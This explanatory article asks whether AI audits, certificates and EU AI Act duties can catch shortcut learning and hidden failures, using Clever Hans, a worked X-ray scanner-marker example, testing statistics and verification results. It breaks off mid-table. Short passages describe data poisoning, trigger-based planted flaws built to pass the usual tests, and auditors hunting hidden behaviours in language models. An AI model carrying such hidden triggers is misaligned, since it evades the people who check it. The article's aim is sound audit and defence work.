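# Auditing and certifying AI systems: can it detect spurious correlations and hidden failures?

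## How a model can pass its tests for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that appeared, in the early 1900s, to read, count and do arithmetic. AI researchers have named a problem after him. A model (a program that has learned a task from examples) can score well on every standard test while relying on a cue unrelated to its task, and then fail when the cue disappears. Laws and standards increasingly call for documentation, audits and certificates for AI systems, but it is hard to say whether these can find such a failure before it does harm. The story of Clever Hans illustrates much of the difficulty.

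Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, spent four years training his horse Hans, using carrots and bread as rewards. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 thirteen people examined him, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. One watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, and they saw no signals. They signed a statement ruling out tricks. Other people could also get correct answers from Hans. One member of the group, a count, had got forty in eight days.

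Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse read numbers off cards correctly in 98% of tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% when nobody present knew it. Hans got 29 of 31 sums right in the first condition and 3 of 31 in the second. Tests with large blinders showed that he depended on seeing the questioner, since he was right 89% of the time when he could and 6% when he could not. He was watching for a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number.

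Hundreds of new questions would never have exposed this, because the cue came with every question. A badly designed test could also have missed the cue. Von Osten's own, smaller blinders let Hans peer round the edge, and in more than a third of those trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans got 72% of these doubtful trials right, so anyone who counted them as "not seen" would have concluded that he needed no visual signal. Stumpf had to explain in December that the signatories of the September statement had looked only for tricks and had never endorsed the idea that the horse could reason.

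### How training picks up a cue

A developer trains a model by showing it many examples, each labeled with the right answer, and adjusting the model's internal numbers to reduce its average error. This procedure doesn't specify how the model should reach the answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of sorting photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in the photographs have water behind them, so a model can do well by using the background rather than the bird.

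The link between water and waterbirds is a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the data at hand but not in general. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model has learned to rely on. Some spurious correlations, like this one, exist in the world. Others come from how people collected the data, for instance if the waterbird pictures all carry one photographer's signature. What counts as spurious depends on the task. A model meant to classify habitats should use the water and ignore the bird, so an auditor cannot identify a shortcut without knowing what the model is for.

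Most datasets contain the real signal as well as the cue, so a model could in principle use the real signal. But neural networks tend to rely on whichever is easier to learn, which researchers call simplicity bias. The real signal may also be noisier than the cue. A model that follows the cue then makes fewer errors on the training data, which is what training is designed to achieve. Large models can be more prone to this problem because they can memorise the few training examples where the cue is misleading, so learning the real signal would barely reduce their training error.

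The usual safeguard is a held-out test, in which the developer sets aside some examples before training and scores the model on them afterwards. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the held-out examples come from the same source and the cue predicts the label just as well in them.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with simple pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. A small network correctly classified new pictures arranged the same way. When the researchers changed the positions, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules would have solved the original test, based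 on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test from the same source cannot show which rule the network learned, however many pictures it contains. Geirhos and colleagues also found that even very large datasets usually contain many such cues, so more training data does not reliably remove the problem.

Developers also use scores on held-out data to choose between candidate models. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that these data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut keeps its high score through selection and final testing.

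### The scanner marker

In an invented example, a hospital supplies 1,000 chest X-rays as a held-out test, 500 from sick patients and 500 from healthy ones. One of its scanners prints a small marker in the corner of each image, and staff send most of the sick patients to that scanner, so the marker appears on 90% of the sick patients' images and 10% of the healthy ones. One model uses only the marker, classifying marked images as sick and the rest as healthy, and scores 90% on the test. Another detects the disease and is right 88% of the time, whether or not there is a marker. A second hospital uses its scanners differently, and the marker appears on half of each group's images. There, the first model's accuracy falls to 50%, while the second's stays at 88%.

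| Group | First hospital: images | Marker model correct | Disease model correct | Second hospital: images | Marker model correct | Disease model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, marker | 450 | 450 | 396 | 250 | 250 | 220 |
| Sick, no marker | 50 | 0 | 44 | 250 | 0 | 220 |
| Healthy, no marker | 450 | 450 | 396 | 250 | 250 | 220 |
| Healthy, marker | 50 | 0 | 44 | 250 | 0 | 220 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 880 (88%) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 880 (88%) |

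On the first hospital's test, the marker model scores two points higher than the disease model, so a developer who goes by the score will pick it. If each signal is a plain yes or no, even a model with access to both would make the fewest errors on this test by ignoring the disease reading. Of the 98 marked images that the disease model calls healthy, 54 belong to sick patients, so following the marker is right more often than following the disease reading. The same is true of unmarked images that the disease model calls sick.

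The average conceals a complete failure on two groups. The marker model misses all 50 sick patients without a marker and raises a false alarm for all 50 healthy people with one. This is a hidden failure, meaning a flaw in a model's behaviour that its standard tests do not show. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain the standard way to bring it into view: divide the cases into groups by label and cue together, as the table does, and look at the group with the highest error. Average accuracy weights each group by its size. For the marker model that gives

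0.45 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% + 0.45 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 90%.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of cases where it does worst, here 0% for the marker model and 88% for the disease model. This measure reverses the ranking, but to calculate it, someone must first know about the marker and record which images contain it. Delzer and Bender found that the methods they tested for correcting shortcuts often depended on such group labels, which are often impractical to produce by hand. They also found that small groups made the choice between models unreliable. With 50 images in a group, an accuracy of 88% has a margin of error of roughly nine points.

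At the second hospital, the marker model does no better than chance. The model is the same, and the patients may be just as sick and the images just as sharp, but the relation between marker and disease is different. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it is used on. If the marker appears on a share *p* of sick patients' images and a share *q* of healthy patients' images, and the two groups are the same size, the marker model's accuracy is (1 + *p* − *q*)/2. At a hospital that marked 10% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, its accuracy would be 10%. Real models rarely depend on one cue so completely, but *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) found that chest X-ray models performed worse once the link between a patient's prior clinical context and the label was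 broken.

Trying the model at the second hospital before selling it there would be external validation, a test on data from a place or time that did not supply the training data. In this example the test would expose the problem immediately, with the score dropping from 90% to 50%, but only because the second hospital happens to use its scanners differently. At a third hospital that used its scanners the way the first does, the model would score 90% again, and everyone involved would be more confident in it than before. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a 2023 paper on clinical prediction, argues for this reason that one favourable external result does not show that a model is generally valid, and recommends repeated testing at many sites over time.

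### Audits, certificates and standards

So far the developer has done all the checking. An audit, often carried out by an outsider, is a structured evaluation of how well a model or the methods behind it meet stated criteria. The criteria may come from a law, a contract or a standard (a published set of requirements).

*Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses the term for any process that shows whether a product, service, process or system meets the relevant requirements. Certification is the form of conformity assessment in which an independent body gives written assurance that the requirements are met. ISO publishes standards but leaves certification to others.

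European law uses "conformity assessment" more narrowly. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements. A product goes through this procedure before sale in the Union, and the term has that meaning from here on. In some cases the procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a European state has designated for the purpose. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the Union's Official Journal has cited it, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

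Any of these checks can be a process audit, which examines an organisation's procedures, controls and documents, or a model audit, which tests the model itself or inspects its workings. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, belongs to process auditing. EVS's *AI management standard*, a guide from the Estonian standards body, says the standard covers leadership commitments, planning, resources and competence, risk assessment, monitoring, internal audits and corrective action. The company behind the marker model could satisfy every item honestly. It might have a testing policy, a trained person in charge of it and a signed record of the 90% score. A process audit could still lead to the marker indirectly, if the company's procedures required a test at an outside hospital and the auditor noticed that nobody had run one.

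What an audit can find depends partly on the auditor's access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access, with partial "grey-box" arrangements in between. With black-box access, an auditor can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. The auditor could still expose the marker model, but would have to think of pasting a marker onto a healthy patient's image to see the answer change. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and run computations on the model's internal workings, and might trace the answer to one corner of the image without having suspected that corner. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents and internal test results. With it, an auditor could count how often the marker coincides with disease in the training images without running the model.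 Auditors and developers disagree about how much access a sound audit requires.

### Accidents and planted flaws

Most shortcuts, like the marker model's reliance on the marker, are unintended. They arise from careless data collection or from patterns in the world that nobody thought about. But an attacker who can tamper with training data may introduce a false correlation on purpose, which is known as data poisoning. This can give the model a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An auditor has to consider both kinds of flaw, and the deliberate ones are likely to be harder to find because the attacker may have designed them to pass the usual tests.

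Researchers also plant flaws, deliberately training a shortcut or behaviour into a model so that they can score detection methods against a known answer. When a shortcut is accidental, nobody can be sure what a detection method has missed.

There are several kinds of evidence on whether audits and certificates find hidden failures, and for each we can ask whether the audit or certificate would have caught the marker.

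The question for mathematical theory is whether any amount of testing could have revealed the marker to someone who did not know to look for it. For the legal texts and technical standards, the question is whether they contain a duty that would have required somebody to check the second hospital, or at least the training data. Case studies of working models record how people came across real shortcuts and what they had to know first.

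Controlled experiments test the tools on planted flaws. Some test whether post hoc explanations, which are computed after training to account for a particular output, would lead a person to notice the corner of the image. Others test slice discovery, an automatic search for groups of similar cases on which a model often errs. This search would have to find the 100 misclassified patients without being told about markers. In other experiments, auditors search language models for behaviours that other researchers have hidden there.

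Records of medical AI products after clearance show whether anyone would have noticed the fall to 50% once the model was in use. Studies of audit laws and of audits at the largest AI developers show what auditors do in practice, including whether they would have received the X-rays.

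## What theory says testing can and cannot establish

Some facts about testing hold for any model, regardless of its internal workings. Encouragingly for auditors, a long run of random tests without a failure puts an upper bound on how often the model fails. The less encouraging results concern where the remaining failures may be and whether anyone could find them.

### What a clean run of tests proves

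Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of the cases it meets in use. An auditor draws *n* of those cases at random, and the model passes all of them. The chance of passing one case is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails often would need a lot of luck to manage that. The auditor can work out the failure rate at which the chance of such luck is down to 5%:

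(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After a clean run of *n* tests, an auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, fewer than one auditor in 20 would see a clean run. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a general form of the rule, in which a tester needs ln(1/η)/ε random cases to encounter a problem of frequency ε with probability at least 1 − η. With η = 0.05, this is about 3/ε.

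So 3,000 clean tests bound the overall failure rate at 0.1%. But if 1% of patients have a rare implant, only about 30 of the tests will involve one, and the bound for those patients is 3/30, or 10%. The model could fail on one implant patient in ten without the auditor noticing. The two bounds are consistent because failing on 10% of a group that makes up 1% of cases adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

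| Group's share of all cases | Tests in the group, out of 3,000 | Ceiling on the group's failure rate | Random tests needed for a 0.1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 30 | about 10% | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3 | about 63% | 3,000,000 |

(The last ceiling comes from the exact equation because the 3/*n* shortcut breaks down for very small *n*.) An auditor who thinks to check for implants can select 3,000 patients who have them and reach the 0.1% ceiling with a hundredth as many tests as random sampling would need, but this shortcut isn't available to an auditor who hasn't thought of implants.

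The calculation assumes that the auditor draws cases at random from real use and that the cases are independent, so 3,000 images of 300 patients provide less evidence than 3,000 images of different people. It also assumes that someone knows the right answer to each case, and that the model and the way people use it stay the same. A public dataset, or whatever images a hospital happened to keep, is rarely a random sample of real use. The calculation assumes nothing about how the model works, so it applies even to the X-ray model that relied only on the scanner's marker. That model failed 10% of its tests, which was a sound estimate of its failure rate at the first hospital.

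### Searching every group

An auditor might try to find failures hidden in groups by testing every group. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied how hard this is in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They imagine a population split evenly by race and sex, and a model that approves only black men and white women, so it rejects every black woman. An auditor who checked race and sex separately would find nothing wrong, because the model approves half the people of each race and half the people of each sex.

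The number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. With *d* yes-or-no attributes, and one group for each set of attributes a person might have, there are 2ᵈ groups. Ten attributes give 1,024 groups, 20 give about a million, and 30 give more than a billion. If a group can also require that an attribute be absent, the count rises to 3ᵈ, or 59,049 for ten attributes.

Data is less of an obstacle than it may appear from these numbers, because the sample needed to estimate all 2ᵈ rates to a given accuracy grows only in proportion to *d*. Doubling the number of attributes roughly doubles the number of examples needed. In the implant example, a small group needed a hundred times more tests, but Kearns and colleagues avoid that increase by multiplying the gap in treatment by the group's share of the population. A gap of 10 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of people therefore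 scores only 0.001, and an auditor using this measure may let it pass.

Finding a group that a model treats badly can take an impractical amount of computation. Kearns and colleagues proved that this problem is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than guessing, even if no rule predicts them perfectly. If a model treats a group differently, knowing who belongs to it helps predict the model's decisions. Any rule that predicts the decisions from people's attributes also picks out a group that the model treats differently. An efficient solution to either problem would therefore solve the other. Under standard assumptions in computer science, every efficient algorithm fails on some datasets, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes.

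This is a worst-case result, and real datasets are often easier. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to find violations in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. They also trained models that roughly equalised false alarms across a very large class of groups. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in later experiments, common methods for making models fair often satisfied the test for single attributes but failed it for combinations.

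If a search finds a badly treated group, anyone can check the finding. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the hardness result means that no efficient method is guaranteed to find every such group. The same caution applies to slice discovery. Searching for badly treated groups, like measuring worst-group accuracy, also depends on someone having recorded the relevant attribute. And an auditor can't demand equal treatment for every conceivable group, because the cases a model gets wrong are themselves a group, with a failure rate of 100%.

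### Models that tie on the test

The marker model scored higher on its test than the other model because the marker predicted the diagnosis better than that model did. But a model can also learn a shortcut that gives no advantage. If several rules work equally well on the data, which one the model learns may be a matter of chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data.

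D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with the same data and code. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values. Their accuracy on the held-out test was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The copies were then given stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's held-out score was a poor predictor of its accuracy on these pictures. The increase in spread varied a good deal between stress tests, and on photographs of objects in unusual settings the spread was only about twice that of the held-out test.

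Ten versions of a model for diagnosing eye disease diverged in the same way on images from a type of camera missing from their training data. The evidence was weaker for a model of skin conditions, where differences between versions clearly exceeded sampling noise for only one skin type.

The language experiments bear most directly on shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in their random seeds, and trained them to judge how similar two sentences were. Their scores correlated with human judgments at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured how strongly each version linked occupations with women or men. The correlation between this measure and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions relied on the stereotype much more than others, and accuracy did not reliably predict which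 ones.

These are old models, but a newer one shows the same effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with two billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) six times, each with a different seed. On held-out recordings from the same source, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the best held-out score did worst. A version with eight billion parameters, adapted with three seeds, showed a similar but smaller effect, with error rates differing by up to 0.06 points on the held-out recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

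More varied training data reduced the random seed's effect on measures of fairness between groups, relative to that of a major design choice. With 460 hours of clean speech, the seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, including harder recordings, it did in only 6 of 30. The experiment covers one family of models and one kind of adaptation, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

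*PolyPythias* (2025), by contrast, reports that accuracy was generally consistent between seeds across fifty training runs of language models, and that the two outlying runs had also shown visible disturbances during training. This is reassuring about ordinary accuracy, but the comparisons used general benchmarks. D'Amour and colleagues' models also agreed on ordinary tests, and only a test aimed at a particular weakness revealed the differences between them.

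An auditor's test results apply only to the trained model that was tested. If a developer retrains it with the same code and data, the new model may get the same score but rely on a different shortcut. This also makes products harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) found by simulation that variation between random seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model beats another. Training several copies and comparing them on stress tests can give a useful warning, because disagreement shows that the training data did not fully determine the model's behaviour. Agreement does not rule out a shortcut, because if a spurious marker is the best predictor available, every copy will probably learn it.

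### Failures that tests almost never meet

Srivastava studied models that behave normally unless a trigger is present, where the trigger is rare in testing but common in use. The trigger need not be deliberate. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers test mostly on clear roads and then sell to someone who lives where it snows.

Let ε be the share of test cases with the trigger, δ the share in use, *m* the number of tests, and *L* the extra loss the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proved that for any way of estimating risk from the test results, there is a model for which the expected error is at least

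(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares two models that behave differently only in snow. If none of the test drives is snowy, both produce the same results, so the tester must give both the same estimate, which will be badly wrong for at least one. The last factor in the formula is the chance that no test drive is snowy, the same expression that led to the 3/*n* rule. Suppose that one test drive in 10,000 is snowy, the tester makes 1,000 drives, and the buyer drives only in snow, where the car always fails. The formula then gives an expected error of at least 0.23, large enough to make the estimate nearly useless.

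This tester uses whatever inputs the test data contain. If a tester can choose the inputs, Srivastava's bound is (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), or about 0.00002 with the same numbers, which is too small to limit testing much. For example, a tester who suspects that snow is a problem can drive in it. However, cryptographic results show that someone can deliberately plant flaws that no efficient test will detect.

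Srivastava also considers a tester with white-box access. If a probe can recognise the trigger perfectly from the model's internals, about 39,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But this tester can also draw samples from deployment, which the other testers could not, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from looking inside the model and how much from having the right data.

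### Proof in place of sampling

Formal verification avoids sampling error by proving that a model has some property for every input in a defined set. The most common kind of proof is a robustness certificate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that a classical certificate applies to one input at a time and guarantees that the model's answer stays the same within a specified set of changes to that input. For example, a certificate might cover every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels at each pixel.

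There are far too many such images to test individually, so a verifier works with ranges. If a pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the first layer doubles it, the result lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The verifier carries these ranges through the network to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the current answer is above the highest possible score for any other, the proof is complete. Often the ranges are too loose to settle the question, so the verifier has to split the problem into smaller cases, and the number of cases can grow enormously.

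*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current state of the art, including results for image classifiers that developers trained specially to make proofs easier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image.

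| Image set and network | Permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The pictures are small and the permitted changes are faint, but the networks built to withstand changes of 8 levels were about 26 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than those built for 2. The wider CIFAR-10 network was more accurate at the 2-level setting but harder to certify.

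The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and some of the properties set for it involved changing a single pixel. The two vision transformers, which share the type of design behind today's large language models, had only about 70,000 parameters each. Within these limits the verifiers are effective. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by proof or by counterexample. The runner-up's makers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Verifiers can also have bugs. The fourth-placed one returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

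Verification is most informative when a system has few inputs and engineers can say exactly what it must never do. One set of problems in the competition concerns networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. These networks have five inputs, so engineers can state a rule that covers a whole region of flight conditions, but they have no comparable way to define the set of all chest X-rays of sick patients.

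Randomized smoothing works on larger models. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each, and takes the commonest answer. A certificate then follows from how decisively that answer won. The formula, as given in *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, is

*r* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*a*) − Φ⁻¹(*b*)).

Here *r* is the size of change covered, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, and σ is the strength of the noise. *a* is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share, and *b* is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, *a* = 90% and *b* = 10%, *r* is about 0.64.

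A randomized smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed model, which averages the original model's outputs over noisy inputs, and it has a small chance of being wrong. Certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs according to *LipNeXt* (2026), and up to hundreds of thousands according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. This method gives certificates that don't depend on chance, and it now works on models with a billion parameters.

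Scale is therefore becoming less of a barrier, but a larger certificate of the same kind would still not reveal that a model relies on the marker. On an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.64 could alter every pixel by about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. A marker that turns 100 black pixels white is a change of size 10. The marker model might get excellent certificates, since faint noise doesn't create or hide a marker. Its certified accuracy at the first hospital could be 90% even if it had learned nothing about disease.

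A verifier could expose the shortcut if someone specified that adding or removing a marker must never change the answer. But anyone who knew enough to write that rule could expose the shortcut with black-box access alone.

### Whether certification needs a theory of the model

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators can't certify deep learning models by testing them the way they test cars and drugs. A regulator sees a product in a few situations and has to draw conclusions about many others, which they think only a causal theory can justify. For example, American crash tests take place mainly at 56 km/h, but because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers at that speed should also protect them at lower speeds. In drug trials, biology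 suggests which patient characteristics matter, such as body weight, and researchers choose participants accordingly.

Deep learning has no equivalent theory, so nobody knows in advance which features of an input will affect a model's output. Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In their six-question benchmark, all the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A model that refuses anything containing "help" gets a perfect score, but it may answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. They would require human oversight of every high-risk use, however well the model scores, and warning labels for other uses.

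The example works because somebody wrote the six questions. If the regulator instead drew 3,000 requests at random from what children say to the toy, the rule about "help" would fail as soon as the sample contained a dangerous request phrased differently, or a child asking for help with homework. If the toy handled all 3,000 correctly, the regulator could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.1%, whatever rule it was using. Even D'Amour and colleagues, who take the limits of testing seriously, accept that a held-out test gives a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source. Randomised trials depend on the same reasoning, and can show that a drug or a clinical AI system works before anyone knows why.

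Stanovsky and colleagues consider representative benchmarks, but object that developers will keep adjusting their models until one passes. This is a serious problem. Suppose a developer has 20 models, each with a failure rate just above 0.1%, and runs them all on the same 3,000 cases. Each model has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. If their failures are unrelated, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the developer will submit that one. An auditor can deal with this, without a theory of deep learning, by drawing a new sample after the developer has committed to a final model. The new sample costs money, and somebody has to label it.

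Their argument is much stronger when the domain changes. Suppose no kind of case is more than *k* times as common in the new setting as in the old one, and the model's failure rate on each kind stays the same. The overall failure rate in the new setting can then be at most *k* times the old one. At the second hospital, sick patients without a marker and healthy people with one each rose from 5% of cases to 25%, while the other two groups became rarer. *k* was therefore 5, and the marker model's failure rate rose from 10% to 50%, the maximum under this rule. For the car in the snow, *k* is 10,000, so the rule gives no useful limit.

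To use this rule, an auditor must know which differences between cases affect the model, and the random sample doesn't provide that information. An auditor who compared the two hospitals by age, sex and severity of disease might find no difference and set *k* to 1. Crash-test regulators know from physics that speed matters and in which direction, but auditors have no comparable theory that would lead them to check for a mark in the corner of an X-ray. Without such knowledge, the safe course is the repeated testing at many sites that researchers already recommend for clinical prediction models, with a fresh random sample each time. A certificate based on random testing can be sound without any account of how the model works, but it must state the place and period the sample came from.

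## What European law and technical standards require to be checked

The European Union's AI Act partly ties a high-risk AI system's approval to where it will be used, by requiring that the data behind it suit that setting. But the Act's technical requirements never mention shortcuts or spurious correlations, so finding the scanner's marker would depend on how companies and inspectors applied much more general wording.

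Some high-risk systems are those used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The others are products, or safety components of products, regulated under the laws in Annex I. Software that diagnoses disease from X-rays is normally a medical device, so it belongs to the second group. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. These duties start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for products, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

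### Duties that could lead to the marker

*Article 9* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, sets the rules on risk management. The provider must identify known or reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system before sale. An inspector could argue that the provider of any X-ray model should foresee that it might rely on some quirk of the hospital that supplied its images, because researchers have documented the problem for years. But it is harder to argue that the provider should have foreseen this particular marker.

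The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed beforehand, but the Act lets the provider choose both. If the company behind the marker model had required an average accuracy of 85%, the model would have passed with 90%. It would also have passed if the company had applied that threshold separately to sick and healthy patients, since it is right about 90% of each. A threshold for worst-group accuracy would have failed it, but only if the groups had been defined using the marker. The term "probabilistic" could cover a statistical guarantee such as the 3/*n* bound, though Article 9 doesn't specify a confidence level or a way of drawing the sample.

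*Article 10*, on data, gives an inspector more to check. The provider must have practices that cover how it collected the data, where they came from, what it assumes they represent and what gaps they have. It must also look for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. Reliance on the marker would arguably count as such a bias once someone noticed it, because a model that misses sick patients affects health.

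The origin of the data is probably the best way to find the marker. X-ray files normally record which scanner produced them, so a reviewer could compare the share of sick patients from each scanner without knowing about the marker. Of the 500 held-out images from the marking scanner, 450 would show sick patients, compared with 50 of the 500 from the other scanners. A careful reviewer would then ask whether the model could tell the scanners apart. However, Article 10 doesn't require this comparison. A provider could record which hospital the images came from, check the mix of ages and sexes, and consider the review complete.

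Article 10 also requires data sets to be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. They must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as that purpose requires. This comes closest to a duty to check the model at the second hospital. A provider that meant to sell the model across Europe would struggle to defend a test set from one hospital. If the stated purpose covered only the first hospital, the same test set would be representative even with the marker in it.

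Even a provider that added images from the second hospital could miss the problem. Article 10 allows a combination of data sets to meet the criteria together. If the company added 100 images from the second hospital to the original 1,000, the marker model would get 950 of the 1,100 right, or 86%, and would still pass a threshold of 85%. The failure would show only if someone reported the hospitals separately. Article 9 says that testing "may include" real-world conditions, so a trial at another hospital is an option that the Act leaves open. No article expressly requires external validation. (The "validation" data in Article 10 are data for tuning and evaluating a model during development.)

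Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to describe where the training data came from, its main characteristics, how the provider selected and labelled it, and which tests and metrics the provider used. The documentation must also explain why those metrics are appropriate and include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. An inspector could use the explanation of the metrics to object if the provider reports only an average score.

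Annex IV also requires accuracy figures for the specific persons or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. A provider would naturally read "groups" as groups such as women or people over 70, rather than the groups used to calculate worst-group accuracy. If the marker were as common in sick women as in sick men, and as common in healthy women as in healthy men, the marker model would score 90% for each sex.

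Hospitals that bought the model would get some of this information. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including its accuracy and robustness. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the accuracy level and the metric. The marker model's instructions could truthfully state an accuracy of 90%, and a buyer at the second hospital could not tell from that figure that the model would be no better than chance there. Article 12 requires the system to keep automatic logs, which could help someone reconstruct a failure. Article 14 requires human oversight, so a radiologist might overrule individual wrong answers, perhaps without realising that they shared a cause.

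### The meaning of robustness

Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of robustness, and systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. A provider could argue that when staff at the second hospital send patients to different machines, this is neither an error nor a fault, and that "inconsistency" means something like a corrupted file.

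*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that these provisions require resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. It places accidental disruptions under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. A fall from 90% to 50% would be a disruption on almost any reading, and machine learning researchers usually treat distribution shift as a question of robustness. But researchers measure robustness in many ways, and the legal wording doesn't specify which to use. A provider might make small random changes to each image and call this a robustness test, which the marker model would pass easily. Nolte, Rateike and Finck want standards and official guidance to close this gap between legal and technical language. Article 15 leaves measurement to later work, with the Commission encouraging others to develop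 benchmarks and methods.

The Act is more explicit about planted flaws. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent and detect data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. This rule would clearly cover the marker if an attacker had added it to the training images, whereas the general language about bias, representativeness and robustness covers the same marker when an ordinary scanner leaves it there.

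### Who does the checking

*Article 43* sets out two main ways to assess conformity. Under internal control, described in Annex VI, the provider alone checks its quality management system, reviews its technical documentation against the AI Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines both the quality management system and the documentation. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the Act's requirements added.

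| System | Who assesses it | Duties start |
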